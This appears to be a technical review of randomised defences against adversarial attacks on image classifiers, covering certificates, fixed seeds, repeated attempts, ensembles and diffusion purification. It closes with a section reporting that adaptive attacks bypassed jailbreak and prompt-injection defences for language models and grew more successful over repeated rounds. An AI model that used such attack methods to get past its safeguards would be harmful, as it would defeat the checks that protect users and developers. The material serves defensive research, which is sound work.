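On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5, 37% at a radius of 1 and 12% at a radius of 3. Larger radii need more noise, which reduces accuracy on unaltered images. The classifiers for these three radii were 67%, 57% and 44% accurate on such images. Certifying one image took 110 seconds, while a prediction without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies.

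The sample also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the program can certify at most about 3.8σ.

### What the certificate leaves out

A certificate guarantees that the answer stays the same near the image the system received, not that the answer is right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a classifier that outputs the same label for every input with a fixed probability of 0.75. Every answer gets a certificate, even though most of the answers may be wrong.

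In experiments, researchers know the correct labels and count only certificates for correct answers. A deployed system does not have those labels, and the image it receives may already be an adversarial example. Cullen and colleagues point out that such an image can also have a certificate. If the attacker's change was smaller than the certified radius, it did not affect the label, but the certificate does not show whether the change was that small.

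An ℓ2 radius also covers only a small ℓ∞ budget, because tiny changes to thousands of pixel values add up to a large ℓ2 distance. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so changing each by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.74. The certificate with radius 0.63 covers all ℓ∞ attacks only up to about 3/255. Slightly rotating or shifting a picture can also change its pixel values by far more than the radius, even though a person would see the same picture.

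Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help attackers. An attacker who sees a published radius can skip the images within it, which cannot change the model's answer, and search further out. The guarantee still holds, but adversarial examples outside the radius become easier to find. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

Their larger worry is that users will hear "guaranteed" and drop other precautions, which would make certificates "security theater". They accept that partial protection is better than none, but argue that a misleading presentation could cancel the benefit. They do not test this prediction about how people will behave.

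An attacker can also try to make the program abstain. Cohen and colleagues note that it will abstain on an image whose two most likely labels are nearly tied, even if the attacker's change is within the original image's radius. For a system that has to act on every image, an abstention may be as bad as an error.

### Fixing the noise in advance

A program generates its random numbers from a seed, a starting number that determines the whole sequence. Resetting the seed before every prediction gives every image the same noise and makes the system deterministic. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023), Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues did this to three randomised defences to find out how much of their robustness came from fresh noise. They attacked each version on CIFAR-10 with projected gradient descent.

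For randomised smoothing, fresh and fixed noise gave the same robust accuracy once the vote included about five noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues used 100 for quick predictions. Lucas and colleagues conclude that the robustness comes from combining several answers. Smoothing with fixed noise has no certificate if the attacker knows the seed, but it was no easier to attack in this test.

The energy-based defence adds noise to an image and then adjusts it in small steps to make it look more like the training data. It chooses the steps using a model that scores how typical an image is. Fresh and fixed noise gave nearly identical results at all four attack budgets compared.

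The diffusion defence, called DiffPure, also adds noise, but then removes it with a diffusion model, a network that produces images by gradually removing noise. An ordinary classifier labels the result. Here fresh noise made a clear difference:

| Noise used for successive predictions | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same noise every time (one seed) | 67% |
| Two seeds in turn | 83% |
| Fresh noise | 88% |

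When the defence cycled through three seeds, it was as robust as with fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues emphasise that the version with one seed keeps 76% of the original robustness, and they attribute most of that to the denoising. But a loss of 21 percentage points is hard to reconcile with their general claim that making a defence deterministic does not reduce its robustness. A system that alternates between two seeds is also not fully deterministic, because it can give two different answers for the same image.

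Later experiments found a much larger drop. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, fixed all the noise in a similar defence and gave the attacker the same noise. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 71.9% to 23.7%. On ImageNet, with a smaller budget and a different attack, it fell from 63.7% to 29.5%.

The disagreement may arise because diffusion models can add noise at two stages, before the denoising and during it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, tested attackers who knew the noise from one stage or from both. A defence with noise at both stages lost most of its robustness only when the attacker knew the noise from both. Lucas and colleagues reset the seed only for the initial noise, which they describe as the defence's only random part. If the denoising also used random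 numbers, their version with one seed still had noise that the attacker did not know. Their attack may also have been weaker. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, argue that inaccurate gradients made diffusion defences look too robust in earlier tests.

The denoising does protect the classifier somewhat. Liu and Wei found that, with the noise fixed, it shrinks the differences between nearby images to about a quarter of their size, so the attacker's change has less effect. But it does not restore the original image. The cleaned images were over three times as far from the originals as the attacked images were.

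Liu and Wei call the 23.7% the defence's genuine robustness and attribute the rest to attackers failing to find the best direction. That goes too far if the defence draws fresh noise for each prediction. The definition of a mixture's adversarial risk assumes an attacker who must choose an input before the noise is drawn, and an attacker who knows the noise is stronger. The 23.7% is therefore the average robustness of the individual classifiers in the mixture. The mixture may be more robust than that because of a matching penny gap, which a test cannot measure if the attacker knows the noise.

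Fixed noise is still useful for testing. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) explains that a randomised classifier has no definite set of adversarial examples, because the same image may fool one draw and not the next. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) advises researchers to check first that their attacks succeed with the randomness fixed, and then to bring it back gradually. If an attack fails even against fixed noise, the randomness is not the reason.

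Lucas and colleagues add a test that works only on deterministic classifiers. It restricts the attack to between one and six directions around an image and checks a grid of points one by one. If the grid contains adversarial examples for images where a gradient attack finds none, the defence may only be preventing that attack from finding them.

They tried this on k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defence that makes a network's gradients erratic. They considered only the images for which at least one search method found an adversarial example. On the defended network, the grid search succeeded on 95% of these images and a single run of projected gradient descent on 63%. On an undefended network, the figures were 98% and 92%. Running the gradient attack 20 times raised its success rate on the defended network to 91%, so repeated attempts made up for most of the difference.

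### A vote over pre-drawn seeds

If the attacker knows the fixed seed, the certificate no longer holds, because the attacker can look for an image on which that particular noise is misleading. Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, show that a vote over enough fixed seeds solves this problem. They draw $t$ seeds once, keep them for all later predictions, and report the majority answer.

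To see why this works with two labels, take an input on which no allowed alteration makes the randomised classifier err with a probability above $1/2-\eta$. For any one alteration, the chance that most of the $t$ seeds give the wrong answer is at most $e^{-2\eta^2t}$. If the attacker can choose among $|A|$ alterations, the chance that the vote fails on any of them is at most

$$|A|\,e^{-2\eta^2t}.$$

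This is small once $t$ is somewhat larger than $\ln|A|/(2\eta^2)$. The same seeds then work for every alteration, so they still work if the attacker knows them.

The number of seeds required grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible alterations, but that number is very large. With a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 numbers that make up a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 values. For η = 0.1 and a chance of failure below 1%, the formula requires about 435,000 seeds. The theorem of Ahmadi and colleagues has a larger constant and would require about 87 million.

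The vote can also fail on inputs where the attacker can push the error probability above $1/2-\eta$. If the randomised classifier has an adversarial risk of 0.2 and $\eta = 0.1$, up to half of the inputs could have an error probability of 0.4 or more under attack, and the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to those inputs. With two labels, some voting threshold always does at least as well as the mixture, but it need not be a simple majority.

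In practice, far fewer seeds were enough. Ahmadi and colleagues tested the idea on a network in which three quarters of the filters in the first layer are random and never trained. The original method, by Minjing Dong and Chang Xu, draws new filters for every prediction. Ahmadi and colleagues instead drew 11 sets of filters, trained a separate network around each, and let the 11 networks vote:

| | 11 networks with fixed filters | 30 draws of fresh filters |
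|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 86.0% | 85.8% |
| Projected gradient descent | 63.0% | 62.5% |
| One-step attack | 66.0% | 64.5% |
| AutoAttack | 67.0% | 65.9% |

The fixed filters did slightly better in every row, so this defence did not need fresh randomness. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fixing the seeds, because each of the 11 networks could adapt to its own filters during training, and training them all takes about 11 times as much work. The attacks may also have been too weak, since AutoAttack left higher accuracy than plain projected gradient descent even though it includes improved versions of that attack.

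### Attackers who try again

Suppose an altered image fools a randomised classifier with probability 0.2. If the classifier uses fresh noise each time, an attacker who submits the image $N$ times succeeds at least once with probability

$$1-0.8^N.$$

This is 0.49 for three attempts and 0.89 for ten. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the network or improve the image between attempts.

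Lucas and colleagues call this the "Nag Factor", after research on children who keep asking their parents for something until they get it. They measured it for randomised smoothing by labelling 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image, grouping the copies into votes of different sizes, and calculating how often a vote would go wrong if someone kept resubmitting the image. Accuracy fell with more attempts when the noise was fresh, but stayed constant when it was fixed, because every attempt received the same answer. Fresh noise did worse for every vote size they tested, including 100 copies.

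Taking more copies makes each vote more reliable, which reduces the problem. The quick prediction method of Cohen and colleagues also abstains when the vote is close, so that it returns a label other than the ideal vote's at most one time in a thousand. But that limit applies to each prediction separately, so over 1,000 submissions the chance of at least one such label could be as high as 63%.

On average, fixed noise is at least as safe as fresh noise against repetition. Lucas and colleagues state that this is always true, but it doesn't hold for every image. If an altered image fools 20% of seeds, there is a 20% chance that it fools the one seed a fixed-noise system uses. The attacker then succeeds on the first attempt and every attempt after that. With fresh noise, the attacker would need five attempts on average.

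### Expected error and the chance of at least one error

Over ten attempts with this image, both systems make two errors on average. With fresh noise, the result can differ between attempts, and the chance of at least one error is 89%. With a fixed seed, there is a 20% chance that all ten attempts cause an error and an 80% chance that none does.

The right measure depends on the harm. If a spam filter lets through ten unwanted messages instead of one, the harm is roughly ten times as great, so expected error is a suitable measure. If an attacker needs only one success, such as opening a face-recognition lock, the chance of at least one error is the better measure.

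The adversarial risk of a mixture uses expected error for a single attempt. For an attacker who may submit the same altered input $N$ times, the corresponding measure is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\rho}\left[\max_{x':\,d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\;1-\bigl(1-e_\mu(x',y)\bigr)^N\right],$$

where $e_\mu(x',y)$ is the probability that the mixture mislabels $x'$ in one attempt. For a deterministic classifier, this probability is always 0 or 1, so the risk does not depend on $N$.

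An attacker's second attempt can remove the benefit of randomising. In the example with four points in a plane, tossing a coin between two linear classifiers lowered the risk from 1/3 to 1/4, because under attack the mixture errs half of the time on points that make up half of the data. If the attacker may try twice, the mixture errs at least once on each of those points with probability 3/4. The risk rises to 3/8, which is worse than using either classifier alone. The same happens in the triangle with three labels, where a second attempt raises the randomised classifier's risk from 1/2 to 3/4, while the deterministic classifier's risk stays at 2/3.

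Experiments that test each adversarial example only once can therefore make a randomised defence look safer than it is. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) makes this criticism of earlier work on diffusion defences. *DiffBreak* reports that such defences collapse when tests account for both randomness and repeated submissions of the same example.

### When repetition is costly

The calculation of Lucas and colleagues assumes that attempts are cheap and carry no risk. Some attackers get only one attempt, such as someone who has to walk past a guarded camera. Others may lose access after a failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability $s$, and each failure leads to a permanent ban with probability $b$, an attacker who keeps trying eventually succeeds with probability

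$$\frac{s}{s+(1-s)\,b}.$$

With $s$ = 0.2, the attacker's probability of eventually succeeding is 71% if the system catches one failure in ten and 33% if it catches half of them. The probability goes back to 20% only if every failure leads to a ban. A ban also has to be hard to evade, since an attacker with ten accounts gets at least ten attempts.

A system can also avoid drawing new noise for an image it has already seen, either by storing its answers or by calculating the seed from the image and a secret key. *ADS-C* (2026) uses a fixed seed for each input in a related problem, altering a classifier's answers so that other people cannot use them to train a copy. Repeated queries return the same answer, so nobody can average the alterations away, as they could if each query drew new ones. The disadvantage is that if an alteration makes an answer wrong, asking again will not correct it.

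Fixing the random seed for each image only stops attackers from getting a new draw by resubmitting the identical image. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* notes that changing a few pixels of a successful adversarial example usually gives another successful one. If the seed depends on every pixel, each small change also produces a new draw, so an attacker can make nearly independent attempts with almost the same image.

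Using one secret seed for all images avoids this, because similar images then receive the same noise. Keeping the seed secret can make attacks much less effective. Liu and Wei designed attacks for one fixed draw of the noise, and robust accuracy was 77.4% when they tested the attacks on a different draw, compared with 23.7% on the same draw. But the seed has to remain secret through all later queries. The attacks on linear sketches show that an attacker can gradually learn a fixed random choice from the answers to queries, although nobody has proved that the same attacks work on diffusion defences.

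An attacker can also try again with different images against a deterministic classifier. The Nag Factor comparison shows constant accuracy for fixed noise because its attacker keeps submitting the same image. If the attacker knows the whole classifier, the usual adversarial risk already allows for an unlimited search, and fresh noise adds the danger that resubmitting the same image may succeed. If the attacker can learn about the classifier only by sending queries, fresh noise also makes the search harder, because a change in the answer may be due to the noise rather than the attacker's last adjustment.

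*Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) tested this by adding noise inside the network. The noise improved robustness against attackers who search by queries, but somewhat reduced accuracy on unaltered images. Attackers who sent each image five or ten times and averaged the answers regained some of their lost effectiveness, even when their total number of queries stayed the same.

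## How much of the measured gain survives an adaptive attacker

The best-known experimental case for randomised classifiers comes from Pinot and colleagues. Their mixture used an adversarially trained network with probability 0.8 and a second network, trained in the ordinary way on attacks against the first, with probability 0.2. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 42% to 55%.

They took more care over the test than most people did at the time. Their attacker knew both networks and the probabilities, took 100 steps instead of the 20 used in training, and calculated the average over the random draw exactly. They also tried a different attack, with three ℓ2 budgets:

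| | Unaltered images | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.4 | ℓ2, 0.6 | ℓ2, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one network | 83% | 42% | 60% | 47% | 35% |
| CIFAR-10, mixture | 80% | 55% | 60% | 57% | 53% |
| CIFAR-100, one network | 58% | 26% | 38% | 29% | 22% |
| CIFAR-100, mixture | 56% | 40% | 45% | 41% | 38% |

Pinot and colleagues warned that their method came with no certificate and that better attacks always turn up.

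### What the figures already ruled out

Simple arithmetic shows that the attack on the mixture was too weak. An attacker can always ignore the second network and attack only the first, which is then right on 42% of the CIFAR-10 images. Even if the second network never makes a mistake, the mixture's expected accuracy is at most

$$0.8\times 42\%+0.2\times 100\%=53.6\%.$$

The reported 55% is higher than that limit. Either the mixture's first network was more robust than the single network in the table, or the attack on the mixture did less damage than an attack on one of its members would have. On CIFAR-100, the same calculation gives a limit of 40.8%. For the mixture to reach the reported 40%, its second network would have to be right on 96% of the attacked images, but no network in the experiment was right on more than 62% of the unaltered images.

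The true limit is lower still, because the second network wasn't trained to resist attacks on itself. Suppose an attacker can fool the second network on every image. On the 42% of images where the first network withstands attack, the attacker fools the second, and the mixture is right 80% of the time. On the other 58%, the attacker fools the first network, and the mixture is right at most 20% of the time. The mixture's overall accuracy is then at most 45.2%, a gain of about three percentage points over the first network alone, and it could reach that only if no single alteration fooled both networks.

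### Why the averaged gradient misses

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) explains what went wrong with the attack. It moved each image in the direction that raised the average loss of the two networks fastest. For linear classifiers, that direction is a weighted average of the directions that would fool each classifier. The attack therefore moves the image toward the decision boundary of a third classifier that is not in the mixture.

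Suppose a fair coin decides between two linear classifiers, and both label a certain point correctly. Classifier A errs once the point has moved 0.9 to the right, and classifier B errs once it has moved 0.9 upwards. The attacker may move it a distance of 1:

| Move | Right | Up | Classifiers fooled | Expected error | Average cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | 0 | A | 1/2 | 0.54 |
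| Straight up | 0 | 1 | B | 1/2 | 0.54 |
| Diagonal | 0.71 | 0.71 | Neither | 0 | 0.60 |

The averaged gradient points along the diagonal, so the attack ends up there and fools neither A nor B. More steps would not help, because the diagonal move has the highest average loss. Adversarial training with ten classes had the same problem, because the network could correctly label the image with the highest cross-entropy. If A erred on moves to the right and B on equally long moves to the left, the two gradients would cancel and the attack would never leave its starting point.

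Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack that works on the members one at a time:

1. Start with the classifier that has the highest probability.
2. Find the shortest way across its boundary, and turn the current alteration in that direction far enough to fool it, without exceeding the budget.
3. Keep the new alteration unless it raises the mixture's expected accuracy.
4. Go on to the classifier with the next highest probability.

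The attack is called ARC, for "attacking randomized ensembles of classifiers". For linear classifiers with two labels, if every member of the ensemble labels the input correctly and some allowed alteration fools at least one of them, ARC is proven to find such an alteration, though not necessarily the most damaging one. For neural networks, ARC treats each network as linear over a short distance and repeats the procedure in small steps, with no guarantee of finding one.

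### The mixture under a better attack

Dbouk and Shanbhag rebuilt the mixture with five network designs. They searched for the probabilities that did best under the old attack, and each time the first network received about 0.9. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was:

| Design | First network alone | Mixture, averaged gradient | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
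| MobileNetV1 | 49.2% | 59.3% | 44.6% |
| VGG-16 | 49.0% | 57.8% | 42.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 51.7% | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.9% | 63.9% | 48.7% |

Under an adaptive attack, apparent gains of 9 to 15 percentage points became losses of 3 to 6. The same reversal occurred under the ℓ2 norm and on three other image datasets. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, the mixture's accuracy fell from 35.9% to 19.5%, below the first network's 24.3% on its own.

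The figures in the last column are close to nine tenths of those in the first. For ResNet-20, nine tenths of 45.7% is 41.1%. A mixture would score about that if the attacker fooled the first network wherever possible and the second was wrong on every image, so the second network contributed almost nothing. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the probabilities and tested with ARC, using the first network alone was always best.

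Running the old attack from ten random starting points and keeping the image with the highest average loss did not expose the problem. The ResNet-20 mixture's accuracy was 63.0%, slightly above the 61.1% for a single run.

The mixture did not change between the two tests, so the fall from 61.1% to 40.7% shows that the first test overstated its robustness. The mixture also did worse than its first member alone, because it was built with a second network that had not been trained to resist attacks. Neither result shows that mixtures fail when every network in them is robust, or refutes the theorem that inspired the method, which assumes an attacker who is penalised for every change.

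Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested an ensemble of three networks from DVERGE, a training method that tries to give each network different weaknesses. Each network was about 87% accurate on images designed to fool one of the others. When one of the three was picked at random with equal probabilities, accuracy was 43.4% under the old attack but only 14.9% under ARC, which means that an image altered by ARC fooled about 2.6 of the three networks on average. An attacker who targets all three networks can often fool them together, even though an attack on one may rarely fool the others.

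### Limits on what an ensemble can gain

A year later, Dbouk and Shanbhag worked out the most a randomised ensemble could gain. With two classifiers, an even split or the better classifier alone always does at least as well as an uneven split such as 0.9 and 0.1. With three, it is enough to compare one classifier alone, two or three with equal probabilities, and one with probability 1/2 and the others with 1/4 each.

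For $M$ classifiers with adversarial risks $R_1\le R_2\le\dots\le R_M$, the risk of any mixture μ satisfies

$$\min_{k}\frac{R_k}{k}\;\le\;R_\varepsilon(\mu)\;\le\;R_M.$$

For example, if the risks are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the three ratios are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3, so no mixture can have a risk below 0.3. The third classifier does not lower this limit because its risk is too high, but one with a risk of 0.75 would lower it to 0.25. No tighter bounds can be derived from the individual risks alone, but for a particular set of classifiers, even the best mixture may have a risk far above the lower bound.

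The formula gives a lower limit of 0.5 on the risk of the mixture of Pinot and colleagues, whose two classifiers have risks of 0.58 and 1. The mixture's robust accuracy could therefore be at most 50%, whatever the probabilities of choosing each classifier. Dbouk and Shanbhag say that the mixture violates a necessary condition for any gain, which is that the number of classifiers is at least $1/R_1$. Their own ResNet-18 and WideResNet versions do violate it, because their first networks have risks below 1/2. The original mixture meets the condition because its first risk is 0.58, so a small gain was possible in principle.

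The upper bound holds because a mixture is never less robust than its members are on average. An ensemble that averages its members' scores can be less robust than its worst member, although in practice it may well be more robust than all of them.

### A repaired training method

Dbouk and Shanbhag used these results to design a new method, BARRE. It trains the first network adversarially. Each new network starts as a copy of the previous one and trains on attacks against the whole mixture, including itself, so it never becomes an easy target, as the second network did in the old method. BARRE periodically recalculates the best probabilities for choosing each network.

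They compared it with single networks and with ensembles whose members they had trained adversarially and separately. Under ARC, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was:

| Design | One network | Random draw, trained separately | Random draw, BARRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 (5 networks) | 42.0% | 45.8% | 47.4% |
| MobileNetV1 (5 networks) | 46.2% | 49.6% | 49.9% |
| ResNet-18 (4 networks) | 48.7% | 51.4% | 52.1% |

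A gain of 3 to 5 percentage points survives an attack built for randomised ensembles. The gains on CIFAR-100 were 3 to 4 points. Training the networks separately already achieves 70% to 90% of the improvement, so most of it comes from having several robust networks to draw from. The gain is also very small compared with the theoretical limit. Five networks with a risk of 0.58 each could in principle have a joint risk of 0.116, but the joint risk for ResNet-20 was 0.526. The attacker can evidently fool several networks at once on most of the vulnerable images.

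A deterministic ensemble is about as robust as a randomised one. Dbouk and Shanbhag compared four BARRE networks with four from MRBoost, a method for ensembles that average their members' scores, and robust accuracy differed by at most 0.1 percentage points in all three designs. The randomised ensemble needs a quarter of the computation per prediction, because it runs one network instead of four. The five small ResNet-20 networks were slightly more robust than a single MobileNetV1 and used about a quarter of its computation. Every member still has to be trained and stored, and the figures are for an attacker who gets only one attempt with each image.

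### Averaging over random transformations

Many other defences randomly transform the image before classifying it, for example by resizing it, so the attacker gets a different gradient with each calculation. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke several such defences with expectation over transformation, in which the attacker averages the gradient over several random draws at each step and follows that average. This became the standard test for randomised defences, and Pinot and colleagues used it. With two networks they could calculate the average exactly, but the loss they averaged does not measure errors.

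In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) tested whether attackers need to average over many random draws at each step. They took five randomised defences that earlier researchers had broken with such averaging and attacked them again using a single draw per step. With suitable step sizes and enough steps, the attacks succeeded on 96% to 100% of images. Against random resizing, the new attack used 200 gradient calculations, compared with 30,000 for the earlier one. The defences had too little randomness to stop a well-tuned standard attack. An attack with many small steps already averages over the noise, because each step uses a new draw.

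Averaging gradients over several draws of the noise does help the attacker when the noise is stronger. Gao and colleagues attacked a classifier that adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, trying to make it output a particular wrong label. With 1,000 gradient calculations per image, the attack succeeded on 40.3% of images when it averaged ten draws per step and on 34.8% when it used one.

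### Robustness that comes from errors

Strong noise also causes many mistakes in a network that was not trained on it. Developers therefore train the network on transformed images until the transformation has little effect on its answers. Gao and colleagues point out that this training also removes the protection. If a network gives the same answer with and without the transformation, an attacker can ignore the transformation.

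They illustrate this with two bell curves centred at −1 and +1, with a boundary at 0. The defence adds a random number with a mean of 1 to each input. With a standard deviation of 1 for that number and an attack budget of 0.5, their formulas give:

| | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random number added | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
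| Boundary moved to suit the noise | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

The second column shows that the defended classifier is right less often under attack than the undefended one. The noise appears to help in the last column, which uses Gao and colleagues' definition of robustness, because that column counts only the inputs that the classifier gets right before the attack. It leaves out the many inputs that the classifier already gets wrong because of the noise. Adding noise cannot help in this example because it has the same effect as choosing at random among parallel boundaries, which never does better than always using the best one.

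They found the same trade-off with real images. One of their tests used BaRT, a defence that chains together random transformations, with up to six at a time. After further training on transformed images, the network's accuracy on unattacked images rose above 90%, but attacks succeeded almost every time.

Their theorem covers only the example with bell curves, so it does not rule out every use of randomness. Their later summary, *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, advises against abandoning randomised defences altogether. It suggests dividing a task into parts that an attacker must fool separately, such as different frequency ranges in speech recognition. A random draw would then change which attack is needed, and this is also the condition for a positive matching penny gap.

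### When randomness disables the test

A weak test can even make a useless defence look like a record. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) put a small image-cleaning network in front of an ordinary classifier and trained it very briefly. It hardly changed the images, but it made the gradients almost useless to an attacker. They then drew one of three such models at random for each prediction:

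| | Best randomised ensemble under AutoAttack | The same ensemble under an adaptive attack | Best RobustBench entry at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 74% | 5% | 71.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54% | 3% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet | 63% | 0% | 59.6% |

The adaptive attack left the front network out when calculating gradients. In another test, with adversarially trained classifiers behind the front networks, an ensemble was 90.8% accurate under AutoAttack but 18.2% accurate under an adaptive attack.

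Randomisation disabled the part of AutoAttack that would have revealed that the gradients were useless, although it did not cause that problem. This part is a search that uses only the model's output scores, not its gradients. Against one ResNet-18 with a front network, the search reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 1%. Against a random draw from three such models, it reduced accuracy only to 74%, because the scores changed from one query to the next and hid which changes to the image had helped.

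AutoAttack can still work on randomised ensembles whose gradients are informative. Boytsov and colleagues built ensembles from three different network designs without front networks. The most robust ensemble was 64% accurate under projected gradient descent and 47% under AutoAttack. Its members averaged 52% under projected gradient descent. A randomised ensemble can't be less robust than its members are on average, so the 52% was probably an overestimate of their robustness, although with only 500 images the gap between 47% and 52% could also be due to chance.

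RobustBench does not accept randomised classifiers, so its current ranking does not compare them with other classifiers. Boytsov and colleagues warn that people may still run AutoAttack on a randomised model and trust the result. AutoAttack prints a warning when it detects randomness, but they found the warning easy to miss.

### Diffusion defences tested again

Defences that clean images with a diffusion model have been harder to assess, because the cleaning involves many random steps. Liu and Wei trace how estimates of DiffPure's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 have fallen. The original paper reported 70.6%. Two later groups used better attacks and found 46.8% and 45.8%. A third group also gave the attacker the random numbers used in the cleaning, and accuracy fell to 16.8%.

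The first drop came from correcting an evaluation error. The last drop came from using a stronger attacker, as in the tests with fixed noise, so 16.8% measures a different quantity and does not correct the earlier estimate.

Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, returned to the attacker who does not know the draw. Calculating an exact gradient through every cleaning step normally takes too much memory, so earlier tests often used approximations. Du and colleagues store the image and the noise at each step, then work backwards and recalculate one step at a time. They tested two diffusion defences and an energy-based one, first with a single cleaning run per prediction and then with the average of 50:

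| Defence | One run, unaltered | One run, attacked | 50 runs, unaltered | 50 runs, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous diffusion, as in DiffPure | 89.0% | 45.7% | 93.3% | 42.8% |
| Discrete diffusion | 85.7% | 40.2% | 92.9% | 35.3% |
| Energy-based | 72.2% | 7.8% | 85.7% | 6.1% |

Averaging 50 runs makes the classifier almost deterministic, so the table also indicates how much the random draw contributes. Under attack, a single run was 2 to 5 percentage points more accurate than the average of 50, but on unaltered images it was 4 to 14 points less accurate. The attacker targeted the average, so an attack aimed at single runs might remove the 2-to-5-point advantage.

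Poor evaluation can also make a defence look too weak. An earlier attack, DiffAttack, reportedly reduced the continuous defence's accuracy to 46.9%. When Du and colleagues reran it and judged each image by 50 cleaning runs, accuracy was 61.6%. They warn against counting an attack as successful after one random run goes wrong, since the same image may not fool the defence on most other runs. Counting that way is appropriate when the attacker can keep trying, but not when the attacker has a single attempt.

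A small test in *Keep It Real* (2025) shows how difficult these judgements are. The first attack on a diffusion defence left accuracy higher than it had been with no attack, so it had clearly failed. A second attack started from 64 correctly labelled images and reduced estimated worst-case accuracy to 14.1% (nine images). But the defence sometimes mislabels images it usually gets right, even without an attack, so the attack may not have caused all of those errors.

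### Attackers who can only send queries

Noise has worked better against attackers who can only submit images and read the network's scores. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) gave such an attacker 2,500 queries for each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the undefended network labelled correctly. The attacker's program keeps a change to the image if it shrinks the correct label's lead over the runner-up.

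They compared two ways of misleading this search. Random noise on the input makes the reported lead unreliable, but also changes some labels. A post-processing program instead leaves every label alone and distorts the reported scores. In Fu and colleagues' version, the reported lead sometimes grows and sometimes shrinks as the true lead gets smaller, so the attacker can't tell whether a change has helped. They tried four attack strategies, three of them designed to cope with misleading scores. For a WideResNet-50, the results were:

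| Defence | No attack | Standard attack | Worst of four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Random noise on the input, weaker | 97.4% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| Random noise on the input, stronger | 95.8% | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| Older score distortion (AAA-linear) | 100% | 73.4% | 22.2% |
| New score distortion, fixed rule | 100% | 72.3% | 60.9% |
| New score distortion, random rule | 100% | 70.2% | 61.3% |

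Noise kept about half of the labels correct under attack and lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 percentage points when there was no attack. A fixed rule for distorting the scores did better, and worked practically as well as a random version of the same rule. Both protect the model by confusing the attacker about the scores, which a deterministic program can do as well as a random one. The older distortion failed because it predictably reversed the direction of progress, so an attacker who noticed this could reverse the search too.

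Fu and colleagues describe their defence and the best attack on it as a Nash equilibrium, but their table of results doesn't quite support this. Against that attack, the older distortion scored 61.9%, slightly more than either version of the new one, so the defender could gain by switching. The new defence has the best worst case of those tested, so it is the minimax choice among pure strategies. With 1,000 images, a difference of one point could easily be due to chance.

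None of the four attacks averaged repeated answers to the same image, although averaging has helped attackers against noise in other tests. The score distortion does not move the network's decision boundary, so it gives no protection against an attacker who has a copy of the network or who uses only the labels. Gao and colleagues also think random transformations can be useful when the attacker has few queries, but add that an attacker may be able to work out which transformations the system uses and then average over them on a copy.

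### Defences for language models

Tests of defences for language models have also used attackers that were too weak. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of them with a success rate above 90%, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority. These results, like the later attacks that evaded DataSentinel, are evidence about the defences and how they were tested, but they provide little evidence about whether randomising helps.

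In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured how much attackers gain when they can respond to earlier failures. Across 21 scenarios, attacks on current language models succeeded 0% to 1% of the time on the first attempt and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time within 15 rounds. Part of that increase may come from repetition alone. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 14% of the time without any adaptation. Results also varied widely between scenarios. Attacks had similar overall success rates against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 7% against GPT-5.4.

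Some developers now use a fixed program outside the language model to decide which actions an agent may take. The program is deterministic and does not depend on the model recognising an attack. Early adaptive testing on a small model found no increase in successful attacks, but almost all published results for such systems come from fixed collections of attacks. Tests of that kind also made the twelve broken defences look strong.
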